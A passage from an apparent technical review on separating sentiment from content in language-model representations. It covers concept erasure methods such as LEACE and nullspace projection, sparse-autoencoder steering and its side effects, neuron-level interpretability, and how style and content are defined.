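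Those seven dimensions contained between 41% and 67% of the squared length of the models' sentiment directions, compared with about 1% or less for seven random dimensions. A probe given only a text's scores on the eight emotions correctly classified 88.7% of tweets in the smaller model and 90.7% in the larger one, while probes given the full activation reached 91.7% and 93.5%. On film reviews, the emotion scores gave 81.9% and 79.1%, compared with 89.1% and 91.3% for the full activation. The gap may be larger for reviews because a reviewer can call a plot predictable without expressing sadness or anger.

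Comparing directions in these models takes some care. Khan and colleagues also subtracted the average direction for the four negative emotions from the average for the four positive ones. The cosine between the result and the sentiment direction was only 0.04 to 0.23. In each model, however, a single dimension accounted for more than 99% of the variation among neutral texts. After the researchers removed that dimension from the emotion directions, the cosine rose to between 0.55 and 0.72.

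Removing the seven emotion dimensions at one layer lowered accuracy on tweets from about 87% to 78% in both models. Removing seven random dimensions lowered it by less than one point, but also changed the activations much less. When Khan and colleagues scaled the emotion removal down to match the random one in size, it lowered accuracy by 2.4 points more than the random removal in the smaller model and 1.1 points more in the larger one. On film reviews, the extra losses were 0.7 and 0.6 points, which were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The models' predictions therefore depend somewhat on these dimensions, at least for tweets. But the dimensions overlap so much with the sentiment direction that the losses do not show that the models use emotion itself.

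### Erasing an attribute with projections

Concept erasure transforms a representation so that probes can no longer predict a chosen attribute. In most published tests, researchers erase gender or race and try to preserve other information, such as a person's profession, but the same mathematics applies to sentiment.

Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and positive and negative reviews are equally common. Both numbers average +1 in positive reviews and −1 in negative ones. Within each kind of review, they vary independently, with variances of 1 for x₁ and 4 for x₂.

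Mean projection, which Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, removes the direction between the two class means. If w is that direction with length 1, each activation becomes

x′ = x − (x·w) w

Here w points along (1, 1). The projection keeps only the difference x₁ − x₂, which averages zero in both kinds of review, so the class means are now equal.

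*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) presents an older method called iterative nullspace projection. It trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, removes the direction the classifier used, and repeats until no new classifier does better than guessing. In the example, the best linear classifier gives x₁ four times the weight of x₂, because x₁ is less noisy. Removing the direction (4, 1) moves the mean of the positive reviews to (−0.18, 0.71) and the negative mean to (0.18, −0.71). These means still differ, so a second classifier can predict the sentiment, and removing its direction deletes the only dimension left, which mean projection would have kept.

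Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that mean projection hid gender in word vectors in one step, while the iterative method needed 10 to 15. The single step also disturbed the words' nearest neighbours less. But they note that a few extreme values can pull a mean away from most of the data and make the projection less effective.

### LEACE

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, gives the exact condition for linear erasure. It proves that no linear predictor of the label can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean activation, or equivalently, every component of the activation has zero covariance with the label.

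A linear predictor's average output for a class equals its output at the class mean, so if the class means coincide, the average output is the same for every class. Under a convex loss, such as the cross-entropy used in logistic regression, variation around that average can't lower the expected loss, so a constant does at least as well. Conversely, if the means differ, a predictor can achieve lower cross-entropy than a constant by giving a small weight to the direction of the difference.

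Many transformations make the means coincide. LEACE is the linear one, with a constant shift, that changes the activations least on average:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − E[X])

Here E[X] is the average activation. W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions and have no correlations. P keeps only the part of the whitened activation that has a covariance with the label, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. The method subtracts the result from the original activation. With two classes and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, the formula reduces to

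r(x) = x − δ [ δᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − E[X]) ] / [ δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ ]

where δ is the difference between the class means. LEACE therefore moves each activation along δ, just as mean projection does. But it calculates how far to move it from Σ⁻¹δ, which takes the variances and correlations into account. In the two-number example, it subtracts 0.8x₁ + 0.2x₂ from both numbers, whereas mean projection subtracts 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂. The average squared change is 3.6 for LEACE and 4.5 for mean projection.

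LEACE reduced the accuracy of linear probes for gender to chance on short biographies encoded by BERT, an earlier language model from Google. A profession classifier's accuracy dropped only from 79.3% to 77.3%. In another test, LEACE erased the part of speech of each word by removing 17 dimensions, while iterative nullspace projection removed 360 and still left some of the information readable.

The choice of erasure method can also change the apparent result of an experiment. Removing part-of-speech information from every layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with an earlier method that ignores correlations between the numbers in the model's representations. Both methods prevent linear prediction of parts of speech, so the extra loss with the earlier method probably comes from damage to other information.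 Using only that method would have led to an overestimate of how much the model depends on parts of speech.

### Four reviews that LEACE leaves unchanged

A representation can have equal class means and still depend on the attribute, as the four reviews from the first section show. Their content code c is 0 for food and 1 for service, and their attribute code s is 1 when the topic and sentiment numbers differ. The mean of (c, s) is (0.5, 0.5) for both the good and the bad reviews. There is therefore no covariance for LEACE to remove, so it returns the codes unchanged, and they still contain the full bit of information about sentiment.

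This arrangement is the XOR problem, a standard example of data that no straight line can separate. A linear probe that calls a review good when w₁c + w₂s + b is positive would have to meet four conditions:

- b < 0 for bad food
- w₂ + b > 0 for good food
- w₁ + b > 0 for good service
- w₁ + w₂ + b < 0 for bad service

Adding the first and last conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0, but adding the middle two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, so no weights satisfy all four. A line chosen by hand can still classify three of the reviews correctly, but logistic regression again gives weights of zero.

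A small neural network solves the problem with two hidden units that output zero instead of a negative number. *Comparing Classical and Quantum Variational Classifiers on the XOR Problem* (2026) explains that hidden units like these let a network form boundaries that are not straight lines. Here the first unit is h₁ = max(0, c + s), the second is h₂ = max(0, c + s − 1), and the output is h₁ − 2h₂.

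| Review | c | s | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The food was bad | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The food was good | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The service was bad | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The service was good | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A language model's own layers contain similar hidden units, so later layers may be able to reconstruct sentiment even if an eraser hides it from every linear probe at one layer.

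### What nonlinear probes recover

In the word-vector experiments, nonlinear classifiers could still detect gender after linear erasure. Iterative nullspace projection lowered a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%, but Ravfogel and colleagues then trained a network with one hidden layer that was right 85.0% of the time. After mean projection, a nonlinear classifier still reached 81.6%. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail, nobody can efficiently hide an attribute from every nonlinear probe without also destroying other information. In the worst case, a representation could contain the attribute in encrypted form, and erasing it would probably be at least as hard as breaking the encryption.

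Some recent methods come close to erasing an attribute, at least on the probes used to test them. Saillenfest and Lemberger's *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes a method that keeps a limited number of dimensions and matches the distributions of different groups' activations. The attribute became steadily harder to recover as the method kept fewer dimensions, and in some settings probes fell to near-random accuracy. Keeping fewer dimensions also leaves fewer for other information.

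In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) measured how much useful information is lost at each step of erasure. Their method lowers the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which adds up squared covariances between many nonlinear functions of the activation and of the attribute. With a suitable choice of functions, the criterion is zero only when the activation and the attribute are independent. In the XOR example, the product (c − 0.5)(s − 0.5) is 0.25 for both bad reviews and −0.25 for both good ones, so a measure of this kind detects the sentiment that LEACE misses. Erasure preserved more of the useful information in more capable models. They attribute this to better disentangled representations, which would mean that some separation improves without anyone training for it.

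The best recent results come from a design much like the autoencoders in earlier sections. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) trains an encoder to turn an activation x into an erased code z, and a decoder to rebuild x from z and the attribute label. Training penalises any dependence between z and the label, using the same criterion. Since the decoder already has the label, z only needs to hold the other information required to rebuild x.

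If the decoder rebuilds x perfectly and z is independent of the label, then z provably contains everything in x except the attribute. The proof assumes that the attribute is independent of the rest of the content, and it does not guarantee that training will meet these conditions.

The next table shows results on the biographies. Each row compares the methods at about the same gender-probe accuracy, where 56% is close to chance.

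| Model | Gender probe | Profession, Simai and colleagues | Profession, Akbari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

The lower figure in each range in the last column is generally for the version without profession labels, which Simai and colleagues do not use either. They also erased race from tweets while trying to preserve sentiment, the kind of task on which Elazar and Goldberg's adversaries had failed. At low levels of leakage, their method preserved more of the sentiment than the earlier one. But some information about gender seems to remain, given Llama's 63%.

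The same decoder can steer text if it receives a different label. Simai and colleagues used it to make the continuations of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model less toxic. Average toxicity fell from 0.163 to 0.074 at the mildest setting and to 0.018 at the strongest. Similarity between the prompt and its continuation fell from 0.387 to 0.352 and then to 0.263, so stronger steering also moved the text further from its subject. Two simpler steering methods reduced similarity by a comparable amount.

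### Erasure when topic and sentiment go together

Even linear erasure can't leave the content intact when the attribute is related to it. In the example of food and service reviews, suppose an activation consists of one number for topic and one for sentiment. The class means differ by −5/12 in topic and by 1 in sentiment. LEACE removes the direction between these means, leaving only the combination with the same average in both classes, topic + (5/12) × sentiment.

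| Review | Share of all reviews | Topic | Sentiment | Number left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, good | 40% | 0 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Food, bad | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Service, good | 20% | 1 | 1 | 1.42 |
| Service, bad | 30% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The remaining number averages 0.75 for both good and bad reviews, so a linear probe trained on all the reviews learns nothing about sentiment from it. But among food reviews, the number is 0.42 for every good review and 0 for every bad one, so anyone who knows the topic can read the sentiment perfectly from the number. Keeping only the topic number would prevent this, but then a linear probe trained on all the reviews could again predict sentiment from the topic.

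*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this conflict is general. When two binary properties are associated, an eraser can hide one from linear probes both in the whole collection and within groups that share a value of the other only if it also destroys all linearly readable information about the other. In experiments on images, the attribute erased with LEACE remained detectable within groups in all four general-purpose image models tested. The gap between whole-collection and within-group results grew with the strength of the association.

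*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) adds a condition to LEACE that leaves the covariance with a chosen task label unchanged. This preserves information about the task but doesn't stop the attribute from leaking within groups. He et al. instead remove the differences between means within each group, and accept that the group itself may reveal something about the attribute. They tested this on chest X-rays, with diagnosis as the group. Within each diagnosis, their version hid whether a patient had a chest tube about as well as LEACE did. It also recovered most of the accuracy that a linear classifier for the diagnosis had lost under LEACE.

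Sentiment can leak within groups even when sentiment and group are not associated. In the texts of Du and colleagues, every tone has as many positive texts as negative ones. The shared sentiment direction is exactly the difference between the two overall means, so projecting it out hides sentiment from any linear probe trained on all the texts used to find it. But the remaining differences vary systematically with tone, so the positive and negative means generally still differ within a single tone. A linear probe trained only on formal texts should still detect some sentiment.

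## Does changing a sentiment feature leave other attributes alone?

Probes and erasure test what a program can read from a model's activations, but rewriting a review requires changing the sentiment and nothing else. When Du and colleagues steered tone, the outcome of nearly every event stayed the same, but they did not try the reverse. In December 2025, Mueller and colleagues changed sentiment inside two language models and measured what happened to three other attributes. They used sparse autoencoders, which are meant to give each concept its own number, to find the features to change.

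### Sparse autoencoders

The usual argument against studying a network's neurons directly is that they seem to mix concepts. Researchers at Anthropic (2023) call many neurons polysemantic, meaning they respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in an image model responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts have to share neurons.

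The autoencoders in earlier sections compress a text into a short code. A sparse autoencoder instead turns one activation vector h from a language model into a much longer list f, in which most entries should be zero, and then rebuilds the vector:

f = max(0, W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

The language model stays frozen while the autoencoder learns W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ by minimising

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the sum of the entries in f. Each entry is a feature, and the matching column of W₂ is the direction that the feature adds to the activation. These columns usually have length 1, since otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking f and enlarging W₂.

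Suppose a model stores three concepts in two numbers, along directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, so each number responds to more than one concept. Each text expresses one concept with a strength of 1. If the autoencoder's three features point in the same directions as the concepts, each text needs one feature with a value of 1, so the sparsity penalty is 1. If the features are rotated by 60°, they can still rebuild every activation perfectly, but each text needs two features with a value of 1, so the penalty is 2. The penalty therefore favors the true factors, whereas nothing favored them in the earlier example of topic and sentiment with rotated axes.

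The penalty can also favour features that mix sentiment with content. Suppose the directions for praise and food are at right angles. A review that praises the food needs two features with a value of 1 each, for a total of 2, but a single "good food" feature halfway between them could represent the same activation with a value of √2, or about 1.41. An autoencoder with spare features may therefore learn the combined feature, especially if praise and food often occur together.

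### Four attributes in every sentence

Mueller and colleagues tested this with sentences from a grammar they wrote themselves, so they knew the correct labels. They generated 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences and labelled each for four attributes:

- voice (active or passive)
- tense (present or past)
- sentiment (positive, neutral or negative)
- subject area, which they call domain (news, science, fantasy or other)

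"The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is in the active voice and present tense, has positive sentiment, and is about science. The dataset included extra sentences that were both positive and about science, to create a correlation between the two attributes. The correlation affected only the autoencoders and probes, because the two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, were already trained.

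They compared several kinds of sparse autoencoder. The ReLU version is the one described above. The Top-K version replaces the penalty with a fixed limit, keeping only the 128 largest entries. The sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) learns from the differences between two sentences' activations, on the theory that sparse changes identify the underlying concepts. A fourth version, SpADE, makes weaker assumptions about how the model arranges concepts.

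Simple probes on the models' activations were almost perfect at detecting the value they were trained on and no better than chance at detecting unrelated ones. Probes also scored clearly higher than the autoencoders on the mean correlation coefficient until the correlation between positive sentiment and science reached 0.9. Scores for probes and SpADE stayed steady up to a correlation of 0.5, while scores for the SSAE stayed steady even when the correlation was complete.

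The autoencoders scored high on DCI disentanglement, meaning that most features tracked only one concept, but low on completeness, meaning that each concept was spread over many features. To find out how many, Mueller and colleagues trained probes that could use only a limited number of features. Accuracy began to level off at about ten features for most autoencoders, but was still rising at 50 for the ReLU version. So even in these simple sentences, no single feature held all the information about positive sentiment.

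### Steering one feature

These scores suggest that changing a sentiment feature should leave other attributes alone but may change sentiment only weakly, since the feature tracks only sentiment and holds only part of it. Mueller and colleagues expected the same. For each of the 11 values, such as "positive" or "past", they chose the feature whose activity correlated most with it. They then set that feature to five times its highest activity in the training data and ran the rest of the model. They also added back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, so that only the edit could affect the result.

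Probes on the model's final layer measured the log-odds of every value before and after the edit. Let Δ(i, j) be the size of the change in value j after steering the feature for value i. Then

independence of i = Δ(i, i) / Σⱼ Δ(j, i)

selectivity of i = Δ(i, i) / Σⱼ Δ(i, j)

Positive sentiment has high independence if steering the features for tense, voice and subject area barely affects it. Selectivity, as before, is high when steering a feature barely affects other attributes. Both sums leave out the other values of the same attribute, because making a text more positive should make it less negative.

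The table gives the mean over all values, with the best single value in parentheses. The second column is the correlation between positive sentiment and science in the autoencoder's training data.

| Autoencoder | Correlation | Pythia, independence | Pythia, selectivity | Gemma, independence | Gemma, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
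| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.23 (0.62) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.76 (1.25) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.72 (1.21) | 0.36 (0.83) |

The first selectivity score, 0.29, means that if a feature changes its own value by 1, the changes in unrelated values add up to 1 / 0.29 = 3.4. This total is large partly because it has many terms. For a sentiment feature, the terms are two voices, two tenses and four subject areas, so the average side effect is 3.4 / 8 = 0.43. (The sum has seven terms for a subject-area feature and nine for a voice or tense feature.) The total also counts some changes twice, since a shift from present to past raises one value and lowers the other. A feature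 that changed all values equally would score about 0.13. At the best mean in the table, 0.84, the average side effect is about 15% of the intended change.

The features are therefore somewhat selective, but far less so than their disentanglement scores suggest. The correlation in the autoencoders' training data doesn't seem to be the main cause, because raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 increased mean selectivity in four of the six comparisons.

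Some of the overlap may come from the autoencoders. At a correlation of 0.1, the ReLU autoencoders left only about half of their features at zero, while public autoencoders for the same models leave more than 99% at zero. But the SSAE on Pythia also left 99% at zero and had the same low selectivity of 0.29, so sparsity alone isn't enough to make a feature selective. Setting a feature to five times its normal maximum may also push the activation into a range that the later layers seldom handle, as happened with large edits to the latent codes of earlier models.

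Log-odds are also an imperfect guide to how much the text changes. If the log-odds of the past tense fall from 6 to 4, its probability falls only from 99.8% to 98.2%, which a reader would probably not notice. The same drop from 2 to 0 takes the probability from 88% to 50%. The few sample outputs that Mueller and colleagues print show some side effects. When they steered the positive-sentiment feature of an autoencoder trained on data in which praise and science were completely correlated, Pythia continued "It has been found that" with a claim about "a high-fidelity material in the air-conditioning system". When they used the feature from an autoencoder trained on uncorrelated data, Pythia wrote about "the most important part of the process" instead.

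Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that their generated sentences cover a much narrower range than ordinary text and that they used only four attributes, all with distinct categories. They studied why steering fails rather than how often it fails in practice. Both models are also small by current standards, and Pythia-70M barely writes coherent sentences.

### Side effects that add up

Two features might interfere with each other, so that steering both at once has a different effect from the sum of their separate effects. Mueller and colleagues tested this by comparing the two. The sum predicted the combined effect almost perfectly, with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00, where 1 means that it accounts for all the variation. They call features whose effects add up in this way disjoint.

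But disjoint features can still be unselective. Suppose steering the sentiment feature raises positive sentiment by 2 and past tense by 1, while steering the tense feature raises positive sentiment by 0.5 and past tense by 2. If steering both raises positive sentiment by 2.5 and past tense by 3, their effects add exactly, but each feature still changes both attributes.

A linear probe always gives this result when it reads the same layer that the researcher edits. If the probe has weights w, adding a sentiment direction a and another direction b to the activation changes its output by w·a + w·b, even if a and b point almost the same way. The sentiment direction is selective only if w·a = 0 for every unrelated probe, which is a much stricter condition. The near-perfect R² suggests that the later layers also respond almost linearly to these edits, but it is weak evidence about whether the features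 overlap.

In principle, additive side effects are easy to correct. In the example, steering the sentiment feature and subtracting half of the tense feature's effect would raise positive sentiment by 1.75 and leave the past tense unchanged. This correction requires a feature for every attribute worth protecting, and the features' effects must not vary between texts.

The side effects may arise because the features outnumber the dimensions available to represent them. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, while some of its public autoencoders have 65,536 features, which can't all be at right angles to one another. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) note in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that even perfect features would have to pass through a limited number of dimensions. Two features that never occur together in ordinary text can then have a strong connection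 that is useless or harmful to the model. Such a connection might have little effect until someone steers one of the features.

### Features that detect and features that control

The feature that best detects sentiment may not be the right one to change. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a distinction that Arad, Mueller and Belinkov drew in 2025 between input features and output features. Input features mainly capture patterns in the text the model reads, while output features have a recognisable effect on what it writes. For example, a feature that is active whenever a reviewer uses the word "delicious" might detect praise without making the model write any. Arad and colleagues found that hardly any features are both.

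Mueller and colleagues therefore repeated their experiment with features chosen for their effect on the output. They scored each feature by multiplying its activity by the final-layer probe's sensitivity to it, which estimates how much the feature contributes to the probe's output. Steering the highest-scoring features changed the intended value much more, but selectivity and independence were slightly lower than before. This makes sense because the selection favors features with a large effect on the target and does not penalize effects on other attributes.

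Another option is to steer many features at once. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) found that the highest-scoring features were not always the best combination for steering sentiment. They tested 32 combinations, each made up of the top 50 features and 50 chosen at random from the next 100, and some steered better than the top 100. They attribute this to feature splitting, in which an autoencoder divides one broad concept among several similar features, some of which get low scores. They therefore also include features whose directions are close to those of the top ones.

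| Method | Llama-2-7B, intended sentiment | Gemma-2-2B, intended sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 38.2% | 38.5% |
| Difference between mean activations | 45.0% | 42.5% |
| Probe direction | 47.6% | 44.8% |
| Features with the largest mean difference | 59.7% | 46.9% |
| The same, with similar features | 62.7% | 47.5% |
| Features with the most mutual information | 65.6% | 44.4% |
| The same, with similar features | 66.9% | 46.4% |

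Including similar features helps in every comparison, but never by more than three points. On Llama, the choice of scoring method matters more, and both sets of features work much better than a single direction. But success rates don't show whether the tense or subject also changed, and fluency on Llama fell from 4.43 without steering to 3.95 with the method third from the bottom of the table. Steering more features could also add each one's side effects.

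### Scoring the target and the rest

*RAVEL* (2024) tests whether an edit changes one attribute and leaves the others alone. It uses facts, such as a city's country, language and continent. A researcher gives a model a sentence about Paris and replaces part of the model's activation with the corresponding part from a sentence about Tokyo. The model should then place Paris in Japan but give the same answers as before about the city's language and continent.

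The benchmark compares five families of methods on Llama2-7B. The best was a version of distributed alignment search trained both to change the chosen attribute and to preserve the others. So a method found more selective directions when it was trained to be selective, and the selection methods above don't include such training. This training requires labels for every attribute to be preserved, which reviews rarely have. The ranking also may not carry over to reviews, because facts about cities may be easier or harder to separate than sentiment and subject.

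Hoang and colleagues used the same task to study how sparse autoencoders divide a fact among features. They searched for the smallest set of features that could control which country Gemma-2-2B assigns to a city. Out of about 65,000 features, the search selected 2,828 in one autoencoder, 3,654 in a second and 12,900 in a third. These counts cover many cities and countries, so they aren't comparable with the ten or so features for a value in Mueller and colleagues' sentences, but they show that an autoencoder can spread an attribute across thousands of features.

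The researchers then removed single features in many different contexts and recorded how the model's scores for its next word changed. Few features changed the scores in the same direction each time. Removing features for facts often had effects that followed a pattern, but the pattern usually involved several directions. Removing features for tasks like copying a word had mostly diffuse effects. A sentiment feature might behave similarly, since praise for a meal and praise for a film use different words. If its side effects on tense also vary with the context, subtracting a fixed amount of a tense feature will correct them in some texts and not in others.

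*AxBench* (2025) tests steering on a larger scale, but for one concept at a time. Its main finding is that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly dispute this. When they used labelled data to select and label the features, sparse autoencoders came close to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights. They also found that high sparsity may not be necessary for successful steering. The two results are compatible if the autoencoders contain useful features that the original selection missed, as the results of Liu and colleagues also suggest. These results don't show whether the features are selective, because a method can reliably produce the requested concept and still alter others.

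### Are neurons separate already?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire questions the reason for training sparse autoencoders at all. Cammarata argues that neurons looked polysemantic largely because early networks were flawed and tools were weak. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata thinks the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both share, so it isn't an arbitrary mixture.

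The neurons here are the hidden units inside each layer of a language model, not the entries of the activation vector, which Mueller and colleagues used as a baseline and found less disentangled than sparse features. A hidden unit computes one number and adds that number times a fixed vector to the activation. Like a sparse autoencoder's feature, it therefore moves the activation along one direction, but the direction comes from the model itself.

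Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, calling each a pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of the poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how much weak activity is counted and what qualifies as one job. *Media Monitor* also reports two objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

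The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), adds experiments on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and uses only some of these groups for each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activity in the chosen experts raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a given passage or a random one. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoder features.

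But a small share of a large model is still a lot of neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The research group, inneratom-ai, has not yet tested Cammarata's 90% estimate. That estimate concerns how many functions each neuron has, so even if it is right, a single attribute such as sentiment could still depend on thousands of neurons. In an early example, the other 4,095 units in Radford and colleagues' model predicted sentiment about as well without the sentiment unit.

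Most of this evidence concerns whether a person can say what a neuron stands for. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (Anthropic, 2026) come closer to studying control, because they examine what each neuron contributes to a model's output and test their conclusions by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, responds to seemingly unrelated inputs, the author of a Gospel and a password-cracking program called John the Ripper, but adds the name "John" for both. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

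This is good evidence that a neuron's own contribution is usually coherent. It is consistent with the findings of Mueller and colleagues, whose sparse features also tended to track one concept each, even though steering a feature still changed several concepts. The 1% figure measures what neurons contribute during ordinary processing, while selectivity measures what happens after someone sets a feature to an unusual value and later layers respond.

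In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap find that steering a model's behaviour through its neurons works about as well as using trained methods. Neurons are attractive because they need no extra training, but this result doesn't show that steering them leaves other attributes alone. A direct test would steer the neurons that contribute to praise and record changes in voice, tense and subject area, as Mueller and colleagues did for sparse features.

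## Does the remaining overlap come from the models or from language?

Adversaries, mutual-information penalties, erasers and feature edits usually leave some overlap between sentiment and content. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites a 2020 study by Jafaritazehjani and colleagues, who concluded that style doesn't separate from content in adversarial encoder-decoder systems. Better training should reduce the overlap if it comes from the way such systems learn, but only up to a point if it comes from the way people write. The right explanation depends partly on what counts as content, which researchers disagree about.

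### Two definitions of content

*Text Style Transfer* (2024), an introductory overview, describes style transfer as changing a text's attributes, such as sentiment, while preserving its "style-independent content". Under this definition, which Subramanian and colleagues share, sentiment is never content, so a rewrite can turn praise into a complaint and still preserve the content perfectly. The definition is coherent, but it makes content depend on the list of attributes. For example, cuisine no longer counted as content when Subramanian and colleagues also taught their model to change a restaurant's category.

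This definition is popular because it fits the available data. *Text Style Transfer* (2020), an earlier review with the same main title, says that researchers often treat the labels in their datasets as the style. It concedes that sentiment is arguably not a style, but most of the models it covers work with any labelled attribute. According to *Style Transfer for Texts* (2019), most papers in the field treat sentiment as style despite such objections.

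Tikhonov and Yamshchikov (2018), in *What is wrong with style transfer for texts?*, illustrate the objection with "this place has great candy" and "this place has awful candy", which they consider identical in style but different in meaning. If "great" were style, the content would be "this place has candy", and a program might then accept "this place has cotton candy" as a neutral version of the praise. The cotton candy example is mainly a problem for crude measures of content, since a better measure would distinguish between the two products. The original pair is a stronger objection, because someone deciding whether to buy the candy learns opposite things from the two sentences.

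Tikhonov and Yamshchikov propose that an attribute is a style only if people can express any information in any version of it. Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020) similarly argue in *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation* that the output of style transfer should be a paraphrase of the input, and that changing sentiment distorts the meaning. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also adopt the paraphrase definition, and none of their datasets concerns sentiment.

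Formality fits this definition much better than sentiment. Troiano and colleagues give the example of "Please, let us know of your needs", which becomes "What do you want?" in informal English. The second version is blunter but asks the same question. One person could sincerely ask both, but couldn't sincerely call the same pizza both awesome and awful. They describe formality as a response to the social situation, whereas sentiment is directed at something, such as the pizza. They agree with Tikhonov and Yamshchikov that sentiment isn't independent of content, and keep it in their hierarchy of styles only "for convenience", because so many researchers have worked on it.

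Wibisono and Wang, in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, define content as whatever the application requires to stay fixed, so sentiment may or may not count as content. This is sensible for building a program, but it lets two researchers examine the same code and disagree about whether the sentiment in it is leakage.

### When topic predicts sentiment

Even an attribute that passes the paraphrase test can overlap statistically with content. People can write formally about anything, but if they mostly write formally about weddings and casually about burgers, a code that records the topic also predicts the formality. The same is true of sentiment. The minimum overlap follows from the definition of mutual information.

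Suppose a content code C determines a review's topic T. Then its information about the sentiment A splits into two parts:

I(C; A) = I(T; A) + I(C; A | T)

Neither part can be negative, so the content code carries at least as much information about sentiment as the topic does.

For example, suppose that 80% of food reviews but only 20% of service reviews are positive, with the two topics equally common. Half of all reviews are then positive, so the uncertainty about sentiment is 1 bit before the topic is known. Once it is known, the remaining uncertainty for either topic is

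−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.722 bits

The topic therefore carries 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits about sentiment. A probe that labels every food review positive and every service review negative is right 80% of the time. No training method can lower these figures while the code still reveals every review's topic.

Training can remove only the other part, I(C; A | T). If the code carried 0.531 bits about sentiment, enough to guess it correctly 90% of the time, 0.278 bits would come from the topic and the other 0.253 would be avoidable leakage. Researchers can look for avoidable leakage by training a separate probe on the reviews of each topic and comparing its accuracy with the majority-class rate for that topic, which is 80% here.

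We can't make this comparison for most published scores because the data lacks topic labels. But for topic alone to explain the 85.2% that Subramanian and colleagues' probe scored after adversarial training, the topics would have to be even more lopsided than in this example. That seems unlikely for subjects as broad as food and service, though not for specific events, such as a waiter insulting a customer.

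The same limit determines how much information an eraser must remove. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) proves that a code with no information about an attribute A can keep at most H(X | A) bits about the original representation X, which is the uncertainty about X that remains once A is known. The proof assumes a finite number of representations, each of which occurs with only one value of A.

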